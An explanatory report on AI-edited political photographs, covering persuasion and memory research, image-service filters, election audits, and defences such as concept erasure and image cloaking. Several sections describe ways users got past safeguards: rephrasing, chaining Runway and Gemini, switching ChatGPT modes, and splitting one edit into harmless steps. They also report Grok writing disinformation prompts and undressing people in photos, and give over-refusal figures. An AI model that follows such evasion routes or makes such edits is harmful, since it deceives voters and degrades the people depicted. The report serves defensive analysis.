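A label can only help if people who believe it also discount the message. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some of the arguments were labelled as written by AI. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels didn't make the arguments less persuasive. A written argument can be good or bad whoever writes it, but a photograph persuades mainly as a record of something that happened, so a label ought to weaken it more.

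An older experiment suggests that even a full explanation has limited effect. In 2018 BuzzFeed and the comedian Jordan Peele made a video in which a fake Barack Obama insults Donald Trump, before Peele appears and explains the trick. For *Deepfakes and disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 British adults either the whole video or one of two versions with the explanation cut out. Similar shares of all three groups believed that Obama had made the insult. However, people who saw the cut versions were much more likely to be unsure whether the video was real, according to Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*.

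Specific corrections look more promising than general warnings. In Dan's experiment, a journalistic fact-check reduced the damage to the politician. A fact-check identifies what is false, whereas a "made with AI" label could refer to anything from an invented crime to a tidied background. Someone who sees that label on the picture of a grinning Marsh does not learn that the grin is false.

### Small changes to a face

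The best-known evidence on subtle changes predates current image models. In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence* (2008), Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues used morphing software to blend candidates' faces with those of individual voters, so that each voter saw a candidate who looked slightly like them. After three studies with over 1,000 voters during separate elections, they concluded that people base their decisions partly on this resemblance, even in high-profile races.

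Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them?* calls the effect moderate and notes that party and policy mattered more. In the study of George W. Bush and John Kerry, the 2004 presidential candidates, the effect appeared only among independents and weak partisans. It also seems to need an unfamiliar candidate, which would make it more useful in a county council race than in a presidential one, where voters know the faces too well.

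Bailenson's team used morphing to do what newer face encoders do with codes, which let a user move one person's features part of the way towards another's. A campaign that wanted to copy the experiment would still need a photograph of each voter and a way to show each one a different picture. It would probably use the technique to flatter its own candidate rather than attack an opponent. The study shows that a change too slight to notice can shift opinion.

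Skin tone is more directly connected to political attacks. In *Bias in the Flesh*, Messing, Plaut and Jabon (2017) devised a way to measure how dark a candidate looks and applied it to advertisements from the 2008 presidential campaign. Darker images of Barack Obama were more common in negative advertisements, especially those that linked him to crime, and these aired more often as Election Day approached. This does not prove that anyone darkened the pictures, since a campaign can pick photographs taken in poor light.

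The researchers then found in an experiment that darker images of Obama could bring negative stereotypes to mind. They also used a 2008 national election survey that measured people's immediate reactions to pictures of him with varying skin tones, and again found a penalty for darker skin. Viewers' familiarity with Obama did not prevent these effects, although familiarity seems to cancel the effect of facial resemblance.

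This study is the closest evidence on the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, whose skin was darker after the edit. It suggests that the darker skin could have affected viewers separately from the tears, whether or not anyone intended it. But the study tested complexion alone, and nobody has run an experiment with that picture. Changing skin and expression together might have a larger effect, or the sobbing might be so conspicuous that the skin tone adds nothing.

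### Altered photographs and memory

A fake can also change what people remember. Weikmann and colleagues review studies from 2007 and 2009 in which doctored photographs gave people false memories, and one from 2018 in which even poorly doctored ones did. Psychologists have suggested that people may confuse the picture with something they experienced, that the picture may make the event seem more plausible, or that it may lower the standard for what they accept as a memory. The last two effects would help explain why a clumsy fake can work.

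Deepfakes of politicians have produced similar results. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports on an experiment that mixed invented political events with other stories. Six per cent of participants who read about an invented event falsely remembered it, compared with 14 per cent of those who got a deepfake and 25 per cent of those who got a better one bought from a commercial service. This is some evidence that quality matters, which Barari and colleagues' comparison of formats could not show. But the effect on political attitudes was modest, and there was none for one of the two stories.

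*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok, 2024) reports that AI-edited images and videos can implant false memories. In one of its examples, a phone automatically removes bystanders from a photograph and keeps no original. If the photograph shows a crime scene, a witness who looks at it later may remember the place without the bystanders and unknowingly give false testimony.

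Among the studies of small changes and memory described here, only this one tested AI edits to photographs. Bailenson's team used morphing software, and the research on skin tone and on doctored photographs needed only ordinary image editing. Those studies didn't require AI, but they show what someone could achieve by using an AI editor for the same purpose.

Marsh's case differs from the crime scene because television cameras and several hundred mourners were at the memorial. A mourner who sees the altered picture a month later might come to remember the grin and then vouch for the fake as an eyewitness. This is conjecture, because the experiments on AI editing did not test memories of political events. If it is right, within-scene edits have an advantage over invented scenes, because nobody has a real memory of Marsh's yacht for the picture to distort.

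### Calling real evidence fake

The liar's dividend is the benefit a politician gains by calling true evidence fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some then read a false denial written by the researchers. One kind of denial stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally behind the politician. In most experiments, a control group read no response.

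When participants had read about the scandal in text, both denials increased support for the politician. Appealing to uncertainty raised it by 0.17 of a standard deviation across the studies, and blaming opponents by 0.21. In the first study, about 44 per cent of the control group said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who had read a denial. Support rose slightly even among people from the opposing party. False denials also won more support than apologies.

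Video was much harder to deny. In two of the studies, the researchers showed the same scandals as short clips and tested four false claims that the clips were deepfakes. Three produced no reliable gain in support. The exception was the denial that blamed opponents, which raised support by 0.14 of a standard deviation in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. The study took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high. Only 8 per cent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 per cent in the first study. The two studies also recruited through different survey platforms, so their participants may have differed. The researchers add that the comparison between text and video is flawed, because a politician denying a written report had only to call it false, while one denying a video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake,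 which is a bigger claim to believe.

A later German experiment also found a liar's dividend for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people a real clip of an American state politician slurring a speech, with the claim that the politician was drunk. The clips featured either Robin Comey of Connecticut or Dade Phelan, the Texas House speaker whose head later appeared on another man's body in a campaign mailer. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated Phelan's leadership at 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. The gap for Comey was about one point.

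These differences are large, but comparing the deepfake claim with an apology exaggerates the dividend. An apology for being drunk confirms that the politician was drunk, so part of the gap comes from the damage done by confessing. The researchers estimated that participants' belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference (0.20 points out of 1.22), which supports this reading. Schiff and colleagues had compared the deepfake claim with silence, which is a fairer baseline. Most of the German participants were students, they could not vote for either politician, and few had any reason to recognise them.

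The evidence is solid for written reports but unsettled for video. The American video data are also four years old, and people have since had many more reasons to doubt what they see. Neither study found that a politician's false claim lowered general trust in the media.

Neither study tested still photographs, although politicians do dismiss them. In 2017 Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos. Precise editing gives politicians a more modest excuse. A politician who calls a whole picture fake has to deny having been in the room, and witnesses can contradict that. It is easier to admit being there and insist that someone altered the expression or added the glass in the politician's hand. Few witnesses could swear to a person's expression at one particular second. It is unclear whether voters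 would accept a partial denial more readily than a complete one.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies compares a subtle alteration with an invented scene. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) comes closest. It showed 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands deepfakes with different degrees of deception. But those fakes altered what a politician said, so the study did not test small changes to a photograph.

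A subtly altered photograph might deceive more people than an invented scene but change fewer opinions. People miss plausible edits more often, and a quick check will confirm the parts of the photograph that are true. But an invented scene can contain a much worse accusation, and it may harm a politician even among people who don't believe it.

A fair test would hold the accusation constant, for example "Marsh did not care about the flood victims". One group would see the real photograph with an accurate caption, and a second would see it with a caption making the accusation. A third would see the photograph with the grin added by AI, and a fourth would see a fake image of Marsh laughing on a yacht on the day of the memorial. A fifth would see a grin added by a professional retoucher with ordinary software, to separate the effect of AI from that of any good forgery. Judges would check beforehand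 that the fakes looked equally realistic and that the accusation seemed equally serious in each.

Participants would first say what they believed about Marsh and how they felt about her. The researchers would ask whether the picture was genuine only afterwards, because the question itself makes people suspicious. They would repeat the questions a week later to test memory. Half of each group would see an AI label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of such labels, used both AI-made and human-made pictures with both true and false claims. The new experiment needs a similar mix to show whether a label makes people doubt false claims in particular or everything that carries one.

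The main obstacle is size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. Weikmann and colleagues had about 200 in each group, enough to detect a difference of 0.28. The gap between a fake and the real thing in their study was about that large, and the gap between two fakes is likely to be smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.15 would take about 700 people per group, or 7,000 for five pictures with and without a label. Schiff and colleagues surveyed twice that number across their five studies.

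The researchers would also need several politicians and several sets of pictures, so that the result did not depend on one unusually good fake. An invented candidate such as Marsh could stand in for the little-known local official and would harm nobody. For familiar faces, they could use retired politicians and tell participants the truth afterwards, as Schiff and colleagues did.

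## Refusals and filters in image services

People often fail to notice plausible edits, so it matters whether an image service can stop harmful ones before the user receives them. A hosted service has several chances to do this, from its written policy to a check of the finished image.

The older parts of this system date from when generators worked only from text, and a request for a fake image of a politician usually had to name the politician. An edit request doesn't need a name, because the photograph already shows who the person is and where she was. The typed request may be harmless with almost any other photograph.

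### From the written rule to the finished picture

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) bans users from editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans pictures meant to impersonate, harass or mislead. Users may generate a new picture of a public figure from text unless that person has filled in a form to opt out. The written policy is therefore stricter about adding a grin to a photograph of Helen Marsh, the invented politician, than about generating a picture of a president from the president's name. But software cannot determine whether a request to change Marsh's expression comes from her press officer or an opponent.

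In ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI runs a language model over each request before it reaches the image generator, and refuses those that seem to break the policy. A request for a wholly new fake has to describe the scene, including Marsh's name, the memorial and the laughter, which gives the language model several details to check. To alter the genuine photograph, a user only has to ask for a smile, an ordinary request that parents also make for school photographs.

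Refusing more requests can prevent more unsafe images, but it can also block more acceptable requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a test of the company's filters on thousands of difficult conversations written by outside testers. With automatic checks on the prompt and the output, the system avoided unsafe pictures 95.5 per cent of the time and wrongly refused 5.9 per cent of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, the system avoided unsafe pictures 97.1 per cent of the time, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4 per cent. On requests meant to resemble everyday use, the extra refusals changed each figure by only 0.3 percentage points. The additional wrongful refusals therefore fell mainly on requests close to the limit of what the rules allow, which probably include a lot of political satire.

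Some services reword a request before generating anything. In 2024 OpenAI's DALL·E 3 did this to every request, and users could not turn it off. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, sent it hundreds of requests that named American politicians, and only about 1 per cent of the reworded versions still contained a name. A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became one for "a Caucasian male politician" doing the same thing, so the resulting picture was not of Walz. This worked because DALL·E 3 had only the text to work from. If the user uploads a photograph of Walz, deleting his name from the request achieves very little, because an editing model can copy his face from the photograph.

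Newer systems can produce a safe picture from a harmful request, and OpenAI trained the slower "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 to do this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that deliberately provocative requests produced a picture that broke OpenAI's rules 22.0 per cent of the time in the standard mode and 6.7 per cent in the thinking mode, before the filters removed any. The same approach could work on edits if the model recognises that the edit is harmful.

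When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image tools in March 2025, a classifier sorted each uploaded image into one of three groups: no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child. The service refused to edit realistic pictures of children. In tests the classifier recognised 97 per cent of the children but only 77.6 per cent of the adults, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat borderline cases as children. ChatGPT might therefore have refused to edit a young-looking candidate's own portrait. The classifier did not identify people, and neither of OpenAI's 2026 system cards describes a step that does. Such a step would probably fail to recognise a minor politician like Marsh.

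The card for Images 2.5 lists a newer measure that analyses the photograph and the request together to find malicious edits. This is the right approach, because adding a smile can improve a school photograph but be insulting in a photograph of a memorial. It is still hard to apply to Marsh, because the software would have to read the sign for the relief fund, work out why everyone looks grave, and establish that the user is not her press officer. A request to undress someone is much easier to stop, because the photograph and the words are enough to show what is wrong.

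The last check examines the finished picture, which works well for catching nudity or gore. It works poorly on the picture of Marsh grinning, which looks like any picture of a woman smiling at a podium. That picture is false because it misrepresents what happened in the room that day, and this can't be determined from the pixels alone.

OpenAI has measured how well the layers work together. In the standard mode of Images 2.0, its provocative requests produced 685 pictures that an automated grader judged to break the policy. The check on the prompt caught 77.2 per cent of them, the check on the image caught 87.3 per cent, and at least one of the two caught 96.1 per cent. If the checks failed independently, the share that both missed would be

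$$0.228 \times 0.127 \approx 0.029$$

or about 20 pictures. They actually missed 27, so they have some blind spots in common, and adding another similar check would help less than its own score suggests.

Those figures combine every kind of violation. The card for Images 2.5 separates them, and the results for its main model differ between political and sexual requests. All the requests were attempts to provoke a violation.

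| Type of request | Acceptable picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |

The political percentages are consistent with a test of 282 requests with one failure, against three for Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that such differences were not statistically significant. The first column shows that nine in ten of the requests OpenAI designed to produce a forbidden political picture produced a picture that its grader accepted. Some of these pictures may have been harmless versions of the request, and others may be pictures that critics would call disinformation but that OpenAI's policy allows. The low failure rate therefore depends on what the policy forbids.

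### Rules on public figures

OpenAI used to have much stricter rules. In January 2024 it promised that DALL·E would decline requests for pictures of real people, "including candidates". Kayser-Bril quotes this pledge in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*. He investigated image generators for the research group AlgorithmWatch before that year's European elections, and found that two of the largest providers did not follow safety measures they had recently announced.

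OpenAI ended its general refusal to depict adult public figures with GPT-4o's image tools in March 2025. The limits on sexual, violent and hateful pictures were the same as those for uploaded photographs of anyone else, and public figures could opt out. OpenAI said the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Joanne Jang, who then oversaw model behaviour at the company, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, as The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reported. She also argued that updating a policy in response to real-world feedback is not a failure.

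Satire is a good argument against a general refusal to depict politicians. Such a refusal blocks caricatures of a president as well as forged photographs, and it protects powerful people from mockery that newspaper cartoonists have long been free to make. It also stops a teacher from illustrating a history lesson. The case for the old rule is that a company cannot tell whether a user will post a realistic picture as a joke or as a smear. A company could compromise by allowing cartoons of politicians and refusing anything that looks like a photograph, and few satirists would lose much.

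An opt-out also helps some politicians more than others. A president has staff to find and submit the form, while a county clerk may not hear of it until after a fake has circulated. Even a clerk who opts out is less protected from edits of her photograph than from newly generated pictures, because a service can block her name with a simple list but needs face recognition software to block her photograph.

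For video, OpenAI chose the opposite default. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* says that the company takes measures to block public figures in its video tool Sora, unless they have set up their own likeness for others to use. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* adds that the first release restricted uploads of images showing a realistic person. The consent rule would protect Marsh from most forgers, but it would also block most satirists, since politicians seldom agree to be mocked.

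OpenAI has not fully settled how to weigh free speech against people's control over their likeness. In October 2025 it paused Sora's depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) quotes a company statement that acknowledged strong free speech interests but said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over their likeness. If OpenAI applied that to every politician, it would have to block most of the satire it cited to justify the change in March.

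Other companies differ at least as much. That same month, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes the results for five of them.

| Service | Figures it agreed to show at a protest |
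|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | All fifteen |
| Meta AI | All except Taylor Swift |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | About half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York |
| Gemini (Google) | Figures including Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Andrew Cuomo, after a recent change |
| Sora (OpenAI) | Only people who had opted in |

Google had been among the strictest companies until an update that October. The table shows what each company permits, not how much harm the images could do. A picture of Harris at a protest, for example, defames nobody and breaks no rule at a company that allows it. The table also provides little evidence about editing. Grok and Meta AI both produced images meant to show Zohran Mamdani, one of the mayoral candidates, but got his face wrong. A user with a photograph of him and a good reference editor would have avoided that problem.

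Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, got around Sora's restrictions and made deepfakes with it within a day of the app's release. Some politicians don't want such protection. Cuomo's own campaign had just run an advertisement in which an AI-generated Cuomo drove a subway train and washed the windows of a skyscraper.

The available test results for Midjourney, an independent image service, date from 2024. They place it among the more permissive services of that period, but are a poor guide to its current rules.

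### Audits around the 2024 and 2026 elections

In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tested Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio with 40 text prompts about that year's presidential election. The tools produced election disinformation in 41 per cent of cases. Midjourney did worst, at 65 per cent. Verdict reported that ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every prompt about a candidate. But if each tool faced the same number of prompts, the tools other than Midjourney averaged 33 per cent. Since none did worse than Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator must have produced disinformation for a fair number of the prompts about voting.

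NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran a smaller test in the same period with 20 requests based on false news stories. Grok produced a usable fake for 16 of them, Midjourney for 9 and DALL·E for 2.

Both of these studies tested services at a single point in time, and Greene and colleagues showed how misleading that can be. They took 200 headlines about eight politicians from reliable and unreliable news sites and had a language model turn each into a request for a photograph, then reword that request. They sent all 400 requests to OpenAI, Stability AI and a smaller service called StarryAI every week from early August to the end of November 2024, for a total of 7,200 requests to each company.

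OpenAI blocked 17.0 per cent of requests on average, Stability AI 14.8 per cent and StarryAI none. OpenAI's rate stayed between about 15 and 20 per cent for most of the period. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, when its rate jumped to about 64 per cent in a single week, and it stayed high until two weeks after the election. During those weeks it blocked 96 per cent of requests about people on the presidential tickets, compared with 31.5 per cent for other politicians. An auditor who tested Stability AI in mid-October would therefore have found hardly any safeguards, even though the service was strict a week or two later.

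Individual decisions were also inconsistent. Only three requests were refused in every week. When either OpenAI or Stability AI blocked a request, the other also blocked it in only about 10 per cent of cases. When OpenAI blocked one version of a request, it blocked the reworded version only 25 per cent of the time, so a user could usually get past a refusal by rephrasing. The resulting picture was still unlikely to show the politician, because OpenAI's system rewrote the prompt. This rewriting was OpenAI's most effective safeguard, and the blocking rate did not capture it.

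The researchers left out open-weight models. They argue that hosted services matter more because ordinary users make most of the misleading political content on social media and lack the hardware and skill to run a model themselves. That was a fair point about 2024, and the volume of requests supports it. In the month before the election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of people on the two main tickets, a figure Greene and colleagues take from the company.

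The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran the main audit of AI tools for the 2026 midterms. Between February and August, its researchers asked image, video and audio tools for evidence to support familiar conspiracy theories, such as official documents admitting fraud or scenes of tampering with postal ballots. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool produced convincing false material. The same chatbots were much more careful with text, and all six that the researchers questioned about election conspiracies rejected the false claims, even under pressure.

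In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center described a test of whether someone could produce fakes in bulk. The researchers asked each chatbot to write a hundred image requests for use in other tools. Most declined. Grok complied, adding that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. Norden thinks this remark came from the instructions that xAI publishes for Grok, which do ban help with nuclear weapons and child sexual abuse material. In a later run, Grok wrote the requests without the remark. Norden was also surprised that image tools often added persuasive details nobody had asked for, including government seals and real officials.

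When the researchers repeated their image tests in October, only one of six generators, OpenAI's, had become safer, according to Ahmed and Doyle's *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (2026). It now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, where earlier it had sometimes produced realistic fakes. Meta AI made a picture of a false executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that Gemini's pictures were more realistic and no longer had a visible watermark, although they still had an invisible one. The other three generators had changed little.

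These accounts give examples instead of failure rates, so they show that a determined user can get such pictures from every service but not how often a casual user would. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) found in late October that OpenAI's new generator produced pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates 80 per cent of the time. This result seems to contradict the earlier accounts, possibly because they concern the voting process more than the candidates.

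The two findings are compatible. OpenAI seems to forbid fake evidence of election fraud and mostly allow pictures of public figures. In 2024 its tools did the opposite, blocking pictures of candidates and letting through some false scenes about voting. NewsGuard's 80 per cent is also far higher than the 0.35 per cent in OpenAI's own political test. The requests were different, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but such a wide gap suggests that the two organisations disagree about which pictures count as failures, a disagreement that better filters would not settle.

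### Grok and other people's photographs

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that they could reply to a stranger's photograph and have Grok undress the person in it or put them in a bikini. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. In January, X limited the image tools on its site to paying subscribers, and a few days later it said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission opened formal investigations that month.

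xAI could have stopped most of these edits without much technical difficulty by checking the photograph and the request together, or by checking the finished picture. But it had chosen a permissive policy well before the scandal. Columbia Journalism Review had reported the previous October that Grok let users create nearly any image they wanted, including sexually explicit ones.

X had also put the editor directly under other people's photographs, so users could alter a picture and post the result without saving it or uploading it elsewhere. The victim often found the altered version in the replies to her own post. Politicians publish photographs of themselves on social networks every day, so the same design exposes them to both sexual and political edits, and the political ones are much harder to filter.

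### Harm spread over several requests

Even a careful filter usually checks one request at a time. Someone could edit the photograph of Marsh in four steps, each removing one sign that the event was a memorial, and then ask for the smile. Brightening a room or tidying a background is ordinary retouching. By the final request, the picture shows a woman at a cheerful gathering, where a smile fits. The combined check on photograph and request would find nothing wrong, because it receives the edited photograph instead of the original.

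Researchers at the Brennan Center needed two services to make a picture of election tampering. They first asked Runway, a company known for its video generator, which drew the scene but left out the one detail that made it incriminating. They then gave the picture to Gemini, which restored the detail at their request. Runway's picture was innocent, and Gemini's edit looked like a minor correction. Ahmed argues that a substitution anyone can reverse is a weak barrier, and that an outright refusal may sometimes be better.

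He has a point about forgery, but partial refusals also have advantages. Honest users still get something to work with, and anyone trying to get around the filter doesn't learn which words to change. Partial refusals are safest when the replacement is hard to undo. In October, ChatGPT's faster mode produced a cartoon of a forged memo. Turning that into a convincing document would take much more work than adding one missing object to a photograph.

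Users can sometimes get around a refusal by switching modes within one product, just as they can by switching between companies. In the spring, a slower version of ChatGPT refused to make a false government memo unless it could mark the memo as fictional, and then refused to remove the mark. The faster version removed it on request. Ahmed reports that OpenAI had closed this gap by October. A company can fix such a gap by itself because it controls both modes, whereas nobody has equivalent control over Runway and Gemini.

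A company can also look for patterns across many requests to its own service. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories. Any one of those stories would have looked like normal writing work, and the operation was visible only across many requests. The case involved text rather than images. Some of the stories had already appeared in legitimate outlets, so this kind of monitoring is better at ending a campaign than at preventing its first results. It would do little to stop a person who makes one altered photograph and closes the account.

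A service could compare each edited version with the first photograph in the conversation instead of with the previous version. This would catch the four-step edit of Marsh if all the steps took place in one conversation. It would also flag many retouchers and advertisers, who often make dozens of small changes, and a forger could avoid it by downloading the picture and starting a new conversation. Companies could tell one another about suspicious pictures, but they would have to agree on what counts as suspicious, and the Tow Center's results show how much they disagree.

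A forger can also make only the last change outside any hosted service, using an open-weight editor on a home computer. There, no filter checks the request to restore a missing detail or add a grin. The only ways left to prevent the edit are to change the model before its release or to protect the photograph before anyone downloads it.

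## Removing a person from a model and shielding a photograph from editing

Concept erasure changes how a model responds to a name, and image cloaking changes a picture file, so the two defences help different people.

### Erasing a name

The usual erasure method keeps an untouched copy of the model as a guide. Training adjusts a second copy until it treats the description "Angela Merkel" as the guide treats "a person". In a flow model, training minimises the gap between the two copies' predictions:

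$$\| v(x_t, c) - v^*(x_t, \hat{c}) \|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished picture, $c$ is the name and $\hat{c}$ is the harmless replacement. The edited model predicts $v$ and the untouched guide predicts $v^*$.

Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, added a push away from the original likeness. They use two distances:

$$d_{\text{pos}} = \| v(x_t, c) - v^*(x_t, \hat{c}) \|, \qquad d_{\text{neg}} = \| v(x_t, c) - v^*(x_t, c) \|$$

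The distance $d_{\text{pos}}$ shows how far the edited model still is from drawing an anonymous person, and $d_{\text{neg}}$ shows how far it has moved from drawing Merkel. Training reduces

$$L = \max(0,\; d_{\text{pos}} - \eta\, d_{\text{neg}})$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the push. Suppose the guide's two predictions lie 10 units apart and $\eta$ is 0.5. Before training, $d_{\text{neg}}$ is 0 and the loss is 10. If the edited model moves 4 units straight towards the anonymous person, the loss falls to $6 - 2 = 4$. It reaches zero after about 6.7 units, and training then leaves the model alone.

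The team tested GEM on FLUX.1, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters. Removing one person took 83 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor and involved training a LoRA add-on with about 7.5 million parameters. A developer would have to merge that add-on into the model before release, because users could otherwise leave it out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team used as a classifier, recognised Merkel in all 100 pictures requested of her from the original model and in none of the 100 requested after her removal. After the team erased Albert Einstein, Gemini still recognised him once.

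### The cost to other faces

Erasing one politician can damage the likenesses of others. After removing Merkel, Grebe and colleagues also requested pictures of Hillary Clinton, Nelson Mandela and Barack Obama. With GEM, the classifier recognised these three in 74.67 per cent of their pictures on average, down from 100 per cent before the removal. With EraseFlow, a method from 2025, the figure was only 16.67 per cent. UCE, an older method that rewrites a few of the model's parameters in a single step, scored 73.00 per cent and took 12 seconds. With 300 pictures per method, the gap between GEM and UCE is too small to mean much.

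Erasing one person from an image model can also change the pictures it makes of other people. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) attributes this to the general knowledge of faces that the model uses for everyone. Its method tries to separate what is specific to one person from that shared knowledge. When the researchers erased Bruce Lee, pictures of Tom Cruise changed less than half as much as they did with an earlier method.

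Erasing more people from a model does more damage to its ability to draw everyone else. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrained only the part of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that processes the text prompt, and erased up to ten celebrities at once. A classifier then recognised the erased people less than 1 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on 100 other celebrities fell from 89.7 per cent with one person erased to 82.6 per cent with ten. That loss is modest, but the test stopped at ten people, and covering the United States Congress would mean erasing more than 500. *TEA* also reports that some rival methods had scored well partly because they drew no face at all.

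People refer to a politician by office or nickname as well as by name, and *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) found that training on varied descriptions of ten celebrities improved both the removal of those people and the preservation of others. Many political fakes show two people together to suggest a friendship or an alliance. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested whether methods could handle requests for such pictures by removing one person, such as Bill Clinton or Elon Musk, and keeping the other. Most existing methods either altered the whole picture or left the target recognisable. In video, a face has to stay unrecognisable in every frame. *EraseSAE* (2026) tested this with Donald Trump, Obama and three other celebrities, and found that two simpler methods left recognisable features in several frames.

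### Why a photograph gets around erasure

These methods break the link between a name and a face. An editor that accepts a reference photograph doesn't need that link, because it copies the face from the photograph. TEA is the clearest example of this limitation, because it changes only how a model processes text, and an uploaded photograph isn't processed as text.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) found in *M-ErasureBench* that erasure methods worked well against written requests but largely failed when the erased concept reached the model through an image. They tested everyday objects on an early version of Stable Diffusion, so their result is only indirect evidence about politicians and current editors, but it fits the reasoning.

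A model has nothing to erase for a little-known politician such as the invented Helen Marsh. Erasure can help a president or a film star, but only against people who type the name into a newly released model, because older copies remain on users' computers. The protection may not hold even in the new model. The GEM researchers did not test deliberate attempts to get round the erasure, and Farashah and colleagues leave open whether TEA would survive further training by a user.

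### How a cloak works

A digital photograph stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. Cloaking software adds a pattern of small changes, $\delta$, to the photograph $x$ under the limit

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon/255$$

With the colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this means no value may change by more than $\epsilon$ of its 255 steps. If $\epsilon$ is 4, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. A viewer will hardly notice such changes, but the software chooses them together so that their effects add up inside the editing model.

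PhotoGuard, a method from 2023, set the pattern for later cloaks. Its cheaper version attacks the encoder $\mathcal{E}$, the network that turns a photograph into the code from which the editor works. As Grebe and colleagues describe it, the software looks for

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon/255} \| \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x_{\text{grey}}) \|^2$$

where $x_{\text{grey}}$ is a plain grey picture. It calculates how each pixel affects the distance between the two codes, nudges every pixel in the direction that shrinks it, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. People still see Marsh at her podium, but the editor receives a code closer to that of a blank grey card. EditShield, from 2024, instead pushes the code away from that of the original photograph.

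### VETO

VETO, from the same laboratory in Darmstadt as GEM, disrupts the attention through which current editors copy details from a photograph. It looks for a cloak that spreads this attention out, and it measures the spread by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \log A_{ij}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the weight that piece $i$ of one picture gives to piece $j$ of the other. Suppose a piece of the new picture that is turning into an eye divides its attention among four pieces of the photograph. If the piece showing the eye gets a weight of 0.97 and the others get 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. If all four get 0.25, the entropy is 1.39, the highest possible for four pieces, and the new piece draws on the eye no more than on the other three. VETO maximises the sum of two such entropies, one for the new picture's attention to the photograph and one for the reverse.

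An earlier method, DeContext, reduces the total attention from the new picture to the photograph, but the remaining attention can still go to the photograph's most useful pieces. When Grebe and colleagues replaced VETO's entropy goal with DeContext's, edits succeeded more often, by 5 percentage points on the editor FLUX.2 and 19 on FIBO-Edit.

The owner of a photograph can't know what a forger will ask for, so VETO computes the cloak with an empty instruction and uses a noisy copy of the photograph in place of the unfinished picture.

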